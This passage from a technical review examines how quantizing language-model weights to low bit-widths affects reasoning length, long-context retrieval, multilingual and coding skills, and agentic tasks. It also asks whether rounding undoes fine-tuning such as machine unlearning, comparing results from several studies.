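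GPTQ may have done better partly because it was calibrated on mathematical reasoning, while AWQ was calibrated on a general text collection. This is unlikely to be the whole reason, since Lian and colleagues calibrated on reasoning throughout their main tests and still found AWQ much worse at 3 bits.

The Meta researchers ran the original and the 3-bit AWQ model on the same text and compared their next-token probabilities. The tokens with the highest average KL divergence included "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which often open a new line of reasoning, while mathematical symbols and formatting had the lowest. Divergence correlated strongly with uncertainty about the next token (the 0.92 mentioned earlier). Hesitation words were two to four times as common among the top 20 candidates for the next token at uncertain positions as at confident ones.

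Rounding can make the model write words such as "Wait" more often even if it doesn't favour them. Suppose "Wait" has a probability of 10 percent and rounding is equally likely to raise or lower its score by 1. Its probability becomes either 23 or 4 percent, which averages about 14. Unbiased noise makes unlikely words more likely on average. An extra "Wait" also matters more than a missing one, because it can reopen a finished problem, while a missing one just lets the model stop. The averages for mathematical tokens are less reassuring than they seem because, like perplexity, they include thousands of easy tokens that can hide the one wrong digit that ruins an answer.

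The researchers then tried to remove the hesitation directly by subtracting a fixed penalty from the scores of 50 such words at every step. A penalty of 1, for example, would lower a 50 percent chance of "Wait" to 27 percent. Across six quantized versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model and five tests, the penalty shortened chains by 12 to 23 percent on average, depending on its size. Penalizing 50 random tokens did almost nothing. Penalizing the 50 tokens that rounding affected least made chains up to 41 percent longer.

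On MATH-500, the penalty cut the 3-bit AWQ copy's overthinking errors from 139 to 58 and raised its accuracy from 47.0 to 61.2 percent, recovering only 14 of the 39 lost points. The improvement suggests that these errors were not all cases where a model writing 23,000 tokens eventually mentioned the right answer without recognizing it, since stopping earlier would not help much in those cases.

Larger models behave differently. The next table compares 3-bit AWQ copies with their originals on all five tests and shows how much each model's accuracy improved with its best penalty.

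| Model | Accuracy, full precision → 3-bit AWQ | Change in chain length | Gain from penalty, full precision | Gain from penalty, 3-bit AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 48.5% → 29.0% | +150% | +2.1 points | +6.2 points |
| Qwen 7B | 63.5% → 57.3% | +22% | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| Llama 8B | 61.3% → 46.8% | +5% | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 70.7% → 66.7% | +14% | +3.4 | +0.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0% → 72.9% | +6% | +1.7 | +0.7 |

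The penalty narrowed the gap between the 3-bit AWQ copy and the original only for the smallest model. The Llama model lost 14.5 points while writing only 5 percent more text, so overthinking cannot explain most of its loss. Overthinking accounts for a large part of the damage in one badly affected small model, but there is little evidence that it explains the losses of bigger ones.

Other results suggest that hesitation grows only once the damage is severe. In *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), which used 40 difficult MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-30B wrote 15.5 hesitation words per 1,000 tokens at full precision and 12.4 at 4 bits, while its accuracy fell from 67.5 to 65.0 percent. A 3-bit GPTQ model in *TempQuant* (2026) hit the length limit in 83.7 percent of its reasoning runs, compared with 2.6 percent for the original. Changing how randomly the model sampled its words mostly delayed the hesitation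 rather than removing it. Meta's 3-bit GPTQ copies were not nearly as bad, so bit-width and quantizer together do not determine how a model will behave.

### Two ways to fail at 2 bits

At 2 bits, some models get stuck repeating themselves. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) compared 2-bit GPTQ copies of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with the originals, allowing up to 32,000 tokens per answer. The researchers recorded whether each chain of reasoning reached its closing marker and whether it looped. A chain counted as looping if the same run of 20 tokens appeared at least four times within the latest 1,024 tokens.

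Long step-by-step reasoning can fail in two ways. In a path-finding failure, the model starts repeating itself before producing an answer. In a commitment failure, it produces an answer but keeps checking or restating it. Commitment failure resembles the overthinking at 3 bits, except that the answer may be wrong.

| Model and test | Full precision | 2-bit GPTQ | Finished chains at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
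| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 95.8% | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, WinoGrande | 88.5% | 77.5% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 93.0% | 65.0% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2026 | 70.0% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 96.1% | 52.7% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 92.4% | 17.2% | 23.6% |

The larger model lost accuracy even when it finished its reasoning. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, it lost 11 points while finishing nearly every chain of reasoning. On AIME 2026, it finished two-thirds of its chains but got only one problem in six right, so at least half of its chains ended in a wrong answer. The smaller model mostly failed to finish.

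Alimaskina and colleagues gave the 2-bit model a short plan that the full-precision model had written. This raised the larger model's MATH-500 score from 65.0 to 80.6 percent but barely changed its scores on tests like WinoGrande. They suggest that the 2-bit model keeps much of the original's knowledge but applies it less coherently. But a plan contains part of the solution, so the improvement does not show that the 2-bit model could have solved those problems alone.

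A separate method, loop rescue, stops the model as soon as it starts repeating itself. If the reasoning already contains an answer, the method returns it; otherwise the full-precision model starts the problem again. Loop rescue raised the 2-bit Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 17.2 to 74.2 percent. Many of those answers came from the full-precision model, so we can't tell from the 57-point gain how much the 2-bit model had solved before it got stuck.

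Under a short token limit, a slow but sound chain of reasoning and an endless loop both count as unfinished. Raising the limit from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens improved the full-precision Qwen3-32B's score on GPQA-Diamond, while the 2-bit copy wrote much more and scored about the same. *Lost in Rounding* (2026) separated slow chains from loops by allowing more tokens, though it studied the rounding of a model's running memory to 16 bits, not of its weights. Of 150 problems that hit a 32,000-token limit only after rounding, 108 finished within 128,000 tokens, and 40 of the other 42 ended in exact loops. The same check on models with 3-bit and 2-bit weights would help show how many of their unfinished chains are merely slow.

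*Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) found that cutting a large mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, from 4 bits to 2 added no loops. Small models seem more prone to looping, even with somewhat more bits. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026), a version of Qwen3-0.6B at 2.79 bits per weight was trained further to imitate the full-precision model, but it still used up its token limit on 95 percent of MATH-500 problems, compared with 27 percent for the original. On the shorter GSM8K problems, the figures were 32 and 5 percent.

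A model can also finish its reasoning and still get the answer wrong. *ThinkBit* (2026) compared two ways of training a 2-bit Qwen3-1.7B and found that the model had mostly lacked the ability to solve the problems. Adding complete reasoning examples raised its accuracy on finished chains from 54.2 to 83.8 percent, while the share of chains it finished rose only from 86.0 to 87.1 percent.

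## Which other skills weaken, and do studies agree on an order?

At 4 bits, some models become much worse at finding a detail in a very long text, and losses tend to be larger in other languages than in English. Larger models lose little skill at coding and following instructions. Studies that compare several abilities mostly find that accuracy falls more on multi-step problems than on everyday commonsense questions, but they agree on little else about the order.

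### Finding one detail in a long text

Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested two Llama 3.1 models and three Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on about 9,700 examples. They compared each original with two 8-bit copies and three 4-bit copies. Two of the 4-bit copies were int4, one made with AWQ and the other with GPTQ. The third was NF4, made with bitsandbytes, a library that quantizes a model while loading it.

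In most of the examples, the model has to find a "needle", such as a number attached to a keyword, in 8,000, 64,000 or 128,000 tokens of unrelated text. These examples come from RULER, which is in English, and ONERULER, which covers 26 languages. In half of ONERULER's questions the needle is missing, and the model should answer that there is none.

On average across all tasks and models, the 8-bit copies lost 0.2 points with FP8, a floating-point format, and 0.8 with GPTQ. The 4-bit copies lost 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with NF4. The largest single loss was 59 points, for Llama 3.1 70B in NF4 on ONERULER.

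That one model accounts for most of NF4's poor average. It lost 32 points across all tasks, so if the five models count equally, it contributes 6.4 points of the 6.9-point average loss. On ONERULER it lost 59 points. A copy that always answered "none", or never did, would fail only half of the questions and lose at most 50 points, so the model must have got worse both at questions whose answer is "none" and at the rest. Qwen2.5 72B, which is almost the same size, gained 0.6 points in the same format on the same test.

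Other models also lost a lot on RULER's longer texts. With NF4, Llama 3.1 8B lost 30.7 points and Qwen2.5 7B lost 29.7. With int4 GPTQ, Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.2 points and Qwen2.5 72B lost 10.3. At 8,000 tokens, the models scored about as well in every format as the originals did.

*“Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death”?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller loss on RULER, where an int4 GPTQ copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.1 percent, 1.7 points below the original. Mekala and colleagues used the same quantized file, so the difference must come from the testing. Their 21.2-point loss covers three retrieval tasks at the two longest lengths, while Kurtić and colleagues averaged over many tasks and lengths. Both results can be right, because the full RULER benchmark has 13 tasks at six lengths, and a loss of 21.2 points on three tasks at two lengths, with none elsewhere, would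 lower the overall score by 21.2 × 3/13 × 2/6 = 1.6 points.

### Why long texts may be fragile

A model finds a needle using attention. For each new token, the network compares a vector called the query with a vector for every earlier token, called its key. It turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and a token with a larger weight has more influence on the output. Suppose the needle's score is higher than that of each of $n$ other tokens by a gap $g$. Its weight is then

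$$\frac{e^g}{e^g + n}.$$

With a gap of 12, the needle gets 95 percent of the weight among 8,000 other tokens and 56 percent among 128,000. If rounding reduces the gap to 11, these figures fall to 88 and 32 percent, a loss of 7 points in the short text and 24 in the long one. A longer text may also contain more near-matches, which start with a smaller gap.

Mekala and colleagues suggest a different cause, rounding errors in the model's position encoding. Llama and Qwen models mark each token's position by rotating its query and key by an angle that depends on the position, and small errors in these rotations may build up over a long text. But the 4-bit formats in this study leave the rotations at 16 bits, as in the original model, so rotation errors alone can't explain why a 4-bit copy does worse.

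The attention example also suggests that tasks with many decoys should have the largest losses, but with NF4 the easiest of the three RULER tasks did not have the smallest loss. The example doesn't explain why one 70-billion-parameter model fails while another of the same size does not. Retrieval doesn't always get worse, even in small models. The 4-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen3-1.7B was better than the original at finding values among random tokens.

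Losses in understanding a whole book are harder to measure. NoCha, the study's third long-input test, gives the model a novel and two similar claims about it, one true and one false. The model has to judge both correctly, and random guessing would do so 25 percent of the time. The unquantized models averaged only about 30 percent, so most of their scores had little room to fall. But on novels longer than 75,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 72B lost 12 points with AWQ and 14 with GPTQ.

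### Languages other than English

On the ONERULER benchmark, quantization to 4 bits lowered scores more in other languages than in English. English scores fell by 2.1 to 4.6 points, depending on the format. In Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil, the four languages with the least text online, scores fell by 4.7 points with AWQ and 8.4 with NF4. In the better-resourced languages, they fell by 3.8 points with GPTQ and 14 with NF4. At 8 bits, no group lost more than 1.3 points.

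Llama 3.1 70B again accounts for most of the 14-point average loss, because its 59-point loss alone lowers the five-model average by about 12 points. The average English loss was at most 4.6 points, so the four-bit copy of that model probably failed much less often in English.

An earlier study by Marchisio and colleagues found larger losses in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Mekala and colleagues did not find this consistently. In their tests, GPTQ did slightly more damage in non-Latin scripts, but NF4 did more in Latin ones.

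Quantization also lowers math scores more in other languages than in English, according to data that Rahimov (2026) published for *Capability-Specific Degradation of Quantized Small Language Models*. He tested seven models with 1 to 4 billion parameters at full precision and in NF4. The benchmarks included GSM8K and MGSM, a set of GSM8K problems translated into other languages. The five models with usable results on both lost an average of 4 percent of their full-precision score on GSM8K and 18 percent on MGSM.

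Those two tests differ in more than language. Rahimov's files label the MGSM task "direct", which in his testing software means the model answers without examples of written reasoning, while on GSM8K it is encouraged to work through the problem. The percentages can also exaggerate small changes. One model, SmolLM2-1.7B, fell from 3.89 to 3.24 percent on MGSM, which is a 17 percent loss but only 0.65 points. Rahimov left it out of the MGSM comparison because its original score was too low.

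Losses may be larger in languages other than English because models see less text in them during training, so correct answers have smaller margins over wrong ones. Calibration on English text could also contribute with GPTQ and AWQ, but it can't explain the NF4 results, because NF4 quantization in bitsandbytes uses no calibration text.

### Code, instructions and longer answers

A well-made int4 model loses little on everyday tasks. Kurtić and colleagues compared int4 versions of three Llama 3.1 models with the originals. They used GPTQ with groups of 128 weights, calibrated it on better text than the usual web sample, and chose each grid's range to minimize the squared error rather than to cover the largest weight.

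| Test | 8B: original → int4 | 70B: original → int4 | 405B: original → int4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.3 → 67.1 | 79.7 → 80.5 | 86.8 → 85.1 |
| HumanEval+ (the same, with stricter checks) | 60.7 → 59.1 | 74.8 → 74.2 | 80.1 → 78.9 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 77.8 → 76.3 | 86.4 → 85.7 | 87.7 → 88.0 |
| Arena-Hard (chat, judged by a language model) | 25.8 → 24.0 | 57.0 → 56.3 | 67.4 → 66.5 |

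No loss in the table exceeds 1.8 points, and many could be noise. The choice of quantizer mattered more for code than for academic questions. The 8B model scored 63.0 percent on HumanEval with AWQ, 4.1 points lower than with GPTQ. On the academic tests, it scored 0.2 points higher with AWQ. For the 70B model, the HumanEval gap shrank to 1.1 points.

Small models keep their coding ability less reliably. In Rahimov's NF4 tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini lost more than a fifth of their HumanEval scores. But Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B improved slightly, and HumanEval is so small that each of these results is uncertain.

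Instruction following usually changes little. On IFEval, six of Rahimov's seven models lost less than 5 percent of their scores, and the seventh, Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost 12 percent. A larger model, Qwen3.8 27B, showed no net change in NF4, according to the model card on FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B bnb 4bit* page. The original and NF4 copies had different results on 56 instructions, but the gains equaled the losses. The card says the test could have missed a loss of up to 2.7 points.

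Mekala and colleagues tested instruction following in a different way, by asking for short stories that met up to 39 requirements. The int4 copies met slightly more of them than the originals (0.3 points more with AWQ and 0.8 with GPTQ), while the NF4 copies met 1.0 points fewer. FP8 lost 1.8 points, although it did well on almost everything else. GPT-4o also judged the stories' coherence, which fell more in small models. Averaged over the formats, the coherence score fell by 6.8 points in Qwen2.5 7B and rose by 0.7 in the 72B model.

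In the same study, the 4-bit copies lost about 2 points or less on factual accuracy when writing biographies. Most of this loss came from answers with no checkable claims, which score zero. Llama 3.1 70B gave such answers 29 percent of the time at full precision and 52 percent in NF4, so quantization may have made it decline to answer more often as well as making it less accurate. Scores fell most for the best-known people, the reverse of the pattern in trivia tests, but the models already did badly on obscure people, so those scores had less room to fall.

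### Agentic work at 8, 4, 2 and 1 bits

In an agentic task, a model takes many steps and has to act on the results of earlier ones. In August 2026, Migdał tested Qwen3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which a model completes programming tasks by typing commands into a computer. He also tested it on GPQA Diamond and on IFBench, which measures instruction following.

| File | Size | GPQA Diamond | IFBench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
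|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 29 GB | No clear change | No change | Not tested |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 17 GB | No clear change | No change | No clear change |
| 2-bit (UD-Q2_K_XL) | 10.7 GB | Slightly lower | No change | Noticeably lower |

The smallest 1-bit file is 6.2 GB. At 1 bit, the model did no better than random guessing on GPQA Diamond, and longer reasoning lowered its score. Migdał considers even the best 1-bit version useless for these benchmarks.

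Agentic coding was the first of the three skills to suffer clearly, at 2 bits. On tasks that both models solved, the 2-bit model took about as many turns as the original but wrote about a quarter more tokens. Output length may partly explain why the losses differed, since the model wrote around 8,000 tokens of reasoning per GPQA question and 4,000 per IFBench question. But Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so Migdał's results at 4 bits can't rule out a loss of several points. How long he let the model reason changed its GPQA score far more than quantization to 4 bits did.

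Another version of the same model did well at 3 bits. FriendliAI's model card for *Qwen3.8 27B 3Bit GSQ* reports a score of 91.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, three questions better than the original's 89.9 percent. Both copies solved every problem on AIME 2025, so that test could not show an improvement and would have revealed only a fairly large loss. These results come from single runs, but the two copies also produced almost the same number of tokens, unlike the 3-bit models whose reasoning grew several times longer.

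Time limits can distort tests of long tasks. The blogger edmcman found that 5-bit and 8-bit files of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored higher than the BF16 file, perhaps because they ran out of time less often. A smaller file generates tokens faster, so it can finish more work before the limit even if it makes more mistakes. Such a result is useful for judging speed in practice, but it is weak evidence of how rounding changed the model's abilities.

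### The same model from different providers

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, some of which compress a model further than its developer did. In *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, the blogger collectgarbage compared services on OpenRouter, a marketplace of model hosts. For each of two models, the comparison included the developer's own service and two quantized versions from other companies.

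The first model was GLM 5.2, which its developer, Z.AI, released in FP8. Other hosts rounded it to a 4-bit floating-point format after training. Their copies wrote 6 percent more tokens per problem, and some answers ran to the token limit, so customers paid the maximum price for an unusable answer. One service that appeared to cost the same as the developer's turned out to be 40 percent more expensive. Six percent more text can't explain that difference, so runaway or wrong answers probably account for more of it.

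The second model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, behaved much more consistently. Its developer used quantization-aware training for MXFP4. Some companies hosted both models, which makes it less likely that their software alone caused GLM's problems, although hosts can use different software and settings for different models. The test involved floating-point formats, so the size of the effect may not carry over to int4.

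### What the side-by-side rankings find

The largest study to rank abilities by their sensitivity to precision is Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*. It covers 293 combinations of model and GPTQ settings and sorts 14 benchmarks into three groups:

- Memorization means recalling a specific fact, as in TriviaQA.
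- Application means using general knowledge, as in MMLU or HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text.
- Reasoning means combining several steps, as in GSM8K.

For each group, Zhou and colleagues fitted the formula

$$-\ln a = A\,N^{\alpha}(\log_2 B)^{\beta}(\log_2 C)^{\gamma}G^{\delta},$$

where $a$ is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. $N$ is the number of parameters, $B$ the number of bits, $C$ the number of calibration passages and $G$ the group size. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. The more negative $\beta$ is, the more the ability depends on precision.

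Suppose a model has a rescaled score of 60 percent at 4 bits. To illustrate the exponents, the table gives the score that the formula predicts at 3 bits.

| Ability | Qwen3: $\beta$ | Qwen3: score at 3 bits | Llama 3: $\beta$ | Llama 3: score at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | −0.964 | 52.8% | −1.596 | 47.7% |
| Application | −0.982 | 52.6% | −1.462 | 48.8% |
| Reasoning | −1.356 | 49.6% | −1.645 | 47.3% |

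Reasoning is the most sensitive ability in both families, but only by 3 points in Qwen3 and less than half a point in Llama 3. Memorization and application rank in opposite orders in the two families. The difference between the families is larger than most of the differences between abilities.

These exponents describe the step from 4 bits to 3 better than the step from 8 to 4. Only 5 of the 165 Qwen3 results behind the fit come from 8-bit models. For reasoning, the formula predicts that a score of 60 percent at 8 bits would fall to 41 percent at 4, a much larger loss than other studies find with good settings.

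Zhou and colleagues fitted the 2-bit results separately. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters collapsed on everything. In models with at least 4 billion, small group sizes and enough calibration text restored much of memorization and application, but reasoning failed whatever the settings. The finding about reasoning may not apply to large models that reason at length, since the 2-bit Qwen3-32B described earlier still solved 93 percent of GSM8K problems.

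The next table puts this ranking beside the others. Rahimov's order uses the average percentage loss across his models.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Bits and quantizer | Scoring | Order, largest loss first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3 | 0.6–14 billion | Mostly 3 and 4 bits, GPTQ | Logarithm of accuracy above guessing | Reasoning, then application and memorization almost level |
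| Zhou and colleagues, Llama 3 | 1–8 billion | 3 and 4 bits, GPTQ | Same | Reasoning, memorization, application |
| Rahimov | 1–4 billion | 4 bits, NF4 | Percentage of the original score lost | Multilingual mathematics, code, English mathematics, science questions, instruction following, commonsense |
| Mekala and colleagues | 7–72 billion | 4 bits, AWQ, GPTQ and NF4 | Points lost | Long-input retrieval, facts in biographies, story requirements |
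| Kurtić and colleagues | 8–405 billion | 4 bits, GPTQ | Points lost | No stable order among code, instructions and chat |
| Migdał | 27 billion | 2 bits, llama.cpp | Points lost | Agentic coding, science questions, instruction following |

Instruction following is among the skills that weaken least in every study that finds a clear order and includes it. Tasks that take many steps tend to be among those that weaken most. Where factual knowledge ranks is less clear, partly because few of these studies test it directly.

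### Why the orders differ

Some apparent disagreements arise because the studies classify the same test under different abilities. Zhou and colleagues count ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, as reasoning, while Rahimov counts it as factual knowledge. HellaSwag is "application" in one study and "commonsense reasoning" in the other.

The labels also mix the type of task with its difficulty. Zhou and colleagues put ARC-Challenge in the reasoning group but ARC-Easy, the easier questions from the same collection, in the application group. Models tend to have smaller margins on hard questions, so rounding would change more of those answers even if both sets needed the same skill. Reasoning may therefore appear sensitive to rounding partly because the questions used to test it are harder.

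The order also depends on how losses are measured. SmolLM2-1.7B lost 18 percent of its score on GSM8K and 17 percent on MGSM, but the drop was 8.9 points on GSM8K and 0.65 points on MGSM. Correcting for guessing also makes some losses larger. The same model's HellaSwag score fell from 72.5 to 70.8 percent, a relative loss of 2.4 percent. Guessing alone would score 25 percent, and measured from that baseline, the loss was 3.7 percent.

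Models differ in which abilities they lose first, even with the same tests, quantizer and scoring. Rahimov compared the order of losses between pairs of models using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average was 0.29, which means that, ignoring ties, the same one of two abilities weakens more in both models about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

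Noise could cause much of that disagreement, since Rahimov ran each test only once. If a model solves half of the HumanEval tasks and quantization flips a tenth of its results, the standard error of the change is about 2.5 points, or 5 percent of the score. The average losses on science questions, instruction following and commonsense were 3.1, 2.7 and 2.6 percent, too close to rank with confidence.

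Model size and quantizer could account for other differences. Rahimov's models have at most 4 billion parameters and use NF4, while Kurtić and colleagues tested models up to a hundred times larger with carefully tuned GPTQ. Code was among the most fragile abilities in the first study but barely changed in the second. Because the studies differ in both size and quantizer, the results don't show which one protected it. Running tuned GPTQ and NF4 on the same small and large models would separate the two effects. Choosing questions with similar margins at full precision would then show how much of any remaining order among skills comes from difficulty.

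## Does rounding undo what fine-tuning added?

Developers fine-tune a finished model to change its behaviour, training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly, so rounding to 4 bits might cancel the change. In the best-known test, models trained to forget certain texts recalled much of them again at 4 bits. But rounding does not simply erase small changes, and other models trained to forget have not recovered what they lost. Fine-tuning also trains models to refuse harmful requests, and this refusal can become weaker or stronger at 4 bits.

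### Why small updates might disappear

When weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, a weight that fine-tuning moves from 0.30 to 0.31 still rounds to 0.3. If nearly every weight rounds to the same value as before fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model's 4-bit copy is almost the same as the original model's and should behave like it.

The argument matters most for machine unlearning, in which developers fine-tune a model to forget private, copyrighted or dangerous material. To preserve everything else, they use a low learning rate (which controls the size of each training step) and penalize changes in how the model handles other text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that unlearning tests typically use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, while Llama 3 8B's original training peaked at 0.0003.

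They give the example of a group whose largest weight is 200. The int4 step is then 25, so a weight at zero has to move by 12.5 before it rounds to a different level. At 8 bits, a move of 0.78 is enough. If the argument is right, rounding to 8 bits should preserve the forgetting, and rounding to 4 should undo it.

### What the 4-bit copies remembered

Zhang and colleagues tested this with MUSE, a set of unlearning tests that uses two collections of text, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. The MUSE developers had fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter models on each collection. Zhang and colleagues then trained those models to forget part of the news or the novels, using two basic methods. Gradient ascent (GA) reverses normal training, so the model gets worse at predicting the text. Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability the model assigns to the text, relative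 to the original model. The researchers combined each method with one of two constraints that protect the model's other knowledge.

The table averages the four constrained combinations. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely the model's output matches the true text when it continues a passage or answers questions about the material. The "never trained" model was not fine-tuned on the text to be forgotten.

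| Test | Original: full precision → 4 bits | Unlearned: full precision → 4 bits | Never trained: full precision → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, continuing a passage | 58.4 → 34.2 | 7.8 → 31.5 | 20.8 → 18.5 |
| News, questions | 63.9 → 54.4 | 34.7 → 51.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 |
| Novels, continuing a passage | 99.8 → 85.3 | 6.5 → 57.6 | 14.3 → 13.6 |
| Novels, questions | 59.4 → 36.8 | 11.3 → 33.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 |

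These 4-bit copies used RTN. GPTQ and AWQ gave similar results on the news articles. The 8-bit copies mostly scored close to the full-precision models. The 4-bit copies also got better at answering questions about material they were supposed to keep. For a model unlearned with one constrained form of gradient ascent, rounding to 4 bits raised the score on these questions from 23.1 to 45.8 on news, close to the 48.2 of the original model's 4-bit copy. Rounding seems to have restored the original behaviour, including abilities that unlearning had accidentally damaged.

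Zhang and colleagues report that unlearned models retain 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and that this rises to 83 percent at 4 bits. They do not explain how they averaged, but the figures can be checked against their scores. Dividing each unlearned model's score by the original model's and averaging over all methods and tests gives 23 percent at full precision. At 4 bits, it gives 62 percent if the divisor is the original's full-precision score, and 86 percent if it is the score of the original's 4-bit copy. Only the 86 percent is close to the published 83 percent, so the published figure seems to compare the unlearned models with the original's 4-bit copy, which has itself lost some of the material.

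A model that had never trained on the news articles still scored 33.1 on questions about them, about half of the original's 63.9, so neither percentage measures a share of knowledge. A fairer measure uses the never-trained model as the baseline. On average, the 4-bit unlearned copies closed about three-quarters of the gap between the 4-bit never-trained model and the 4-bit original. The recovery is real and large by any of these measures. The scores before rounding are less certain, because the paper gives two different sets of full-precision scores for three of the models that had unlearned the novels, with identical 4-bit scores in both.

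The same table also contains evidence that the rounding-away argument is too simple. The original models learned the news and the novels through fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001, the same rate that Zhang and colleagues used for unlearning. If rounding erased all such small updates, the 4-bit originals should have done no better than the never-trained models. Instead, they kept 42 to 84 percent of their advantage, depending on the test. The original fine-tuning may have changed the weights more than unlearning did, however, since an equal learning rate does not guarantee an equal total change.

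### QUAIL counts the weights that round back

In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) used gradient ascent with a constraint to make a Llama 2 7B model forget news articles. This unlearning moved the average weight by 0.00003 and left 83 percent of the weights unchanged in the 16-bit file. When they rounded the models from before and after unlearning to 4 bits, at least 99.94 percent of the weights rounded to the same level in both.

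That overlap is higher than it would be in a normal int4 file, because Mishra and Mehreen used either one grid for the whole model, with a step of 0.268, or one for each matrix. A normal file has a separate grid for each group of 64 or 128 weights. Those grids are much finer, so more of the updates would change a weight's rounded value. The overlap is also a poor guide to behaviour, because on the same coarse grids it was already about 99 percent at 8 bits, the precision at which forgetting survived in the earlier study.

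To remedy this, Mishra and Mehreen add a penalty during unlearning whenever a token's score on the forgotten text is within 0.5 of the original model's score. The penalty for each token is the shortfall, so a score that has moved by 0.2 in either direction adds 0.3, and one that has moved by 0.5 or more adds nothing. They average these shortfalls over the whole vocabulary, and argue that a difference of at least 0.5 forces weights to cross into new grid cells.

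The argument has two gaps. A score depends on many weights, so it can change by 0.5 while each weight changes only slightly. Training could also satisfy the penalty by raising every score by 0.5, which would leave all the model's probabilities, and therefore its memory of the text, unchanged.

The results do not show the claimed improvement either. The 4-bit model scored 24.4 on continuing news passages without the penalty, and between 24.2 and 37.0 across ten settings with it. A 4-bit model that had never had to forget scored 36.2. Privacy leakage measures whether an outsider can tell which texts a model trained on. The setting that Mishra and Mehreen single out for low leakage achieved it only at full precision, where the model had forgotten little. At 4 bits, its leakage matched the original model's.

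### Rounding preserves the average change

Rounding does not necessarily erase the small weight changes made by fine-tuning. Some weights start close to the boundary between two rounded values, so a small change can move them by a full step. These larger moves can make up for all the weights whose rounded values stay the same. This result comes from a short derivation, not an experiment.

Let the step be $\Delta$ and let fine-tuning add $u$ to a weight, with $u$ smaller than $\Delta$. If weights are spread evenly between the grid levels, a share $u/\Delta$ of them crosses into the next cell. The change $d$ in the rounded weight is $\Delta$ for those and 0 for the rest, so

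$$\mathbb{E}[d] = \frac{u}{\Delta}\cdot\Delta = u, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(d) = u\Delta - u^2.$$

If the rounding step is 0.1 and fine-tuning adds 0.01 to each weight, 90 percent of weights round to the same value as before and 10 percent round to a value 0.1 higher. The average change is still 0.01, but the changes now have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.001-0.0001}=0.03$, three times the size of the update.

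Whether the update survives rounding therefore depends on how many weights contribute to it and how far their changes cancel out. Suppose 4,096 weights have equally strong inputs, and fine-tuning changes each by 0.01 in the direction that raises the layer's output. Together, the changes raise the output by 41 times the strength of one input. The random error from rounding grows only with the square root of the number of weights, to $\sqrt{4096}\times 0.03 = 1.9$, so it barely affects the result. Now suppose that 2,098 of the changes raise the output and 1,998 lower it. The total is only 1.0, which a rounding error of 1.9 can easily swamp.

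The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Weights are spread evenly within their grid cells, whichever way fine-tuning pushes them.
- Whether one weight jumps does not depend on whether another does.
- Fine-tuning leaves each group's scale alone. If it changes the largest weight, the whole grid shifts.
- The quantizer rounds each weight separately, as RTN does and GPTQ does not.
- The model's behaviour changes in proportion to the change in the layer's output.

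The last assumption may be the one that fails in unlearned models. Constrained unlearning must change the model's response to one set of texts without changing its response to similar ones, so its updates may have to be finely balanced. Rounding also typically moves each weight by $0.1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.03$, three times as far as the example update did. If the model forgets only within a small region around its new weights, a random change of that size could restore the knowledge even though the update survives on average.

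*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. It describes an unlearning method that makes the region of successful forgetting broader and smoother, and reports that models recover less of the forgotten knowledge at 4 bits as a result. A better test would be to add random error to an unlearned model's weights, matched in size to the rounding error. If the knowledge returned then too, rounding back to the old levels could not be the whole cause.

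### Forgetting can survive tiny updates

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) unintentionally tested the derivation in *Forgetting That Sticks*. They applied several unlearning methods to two eight-billion-parameter models and then converted the models to NF4. The existing methods' average updates were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between NF4 levels. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that such updates "round to zero". By the derivation, about 0.1 to 2 percent of the weights should instead jump to another level, preserving the average change.

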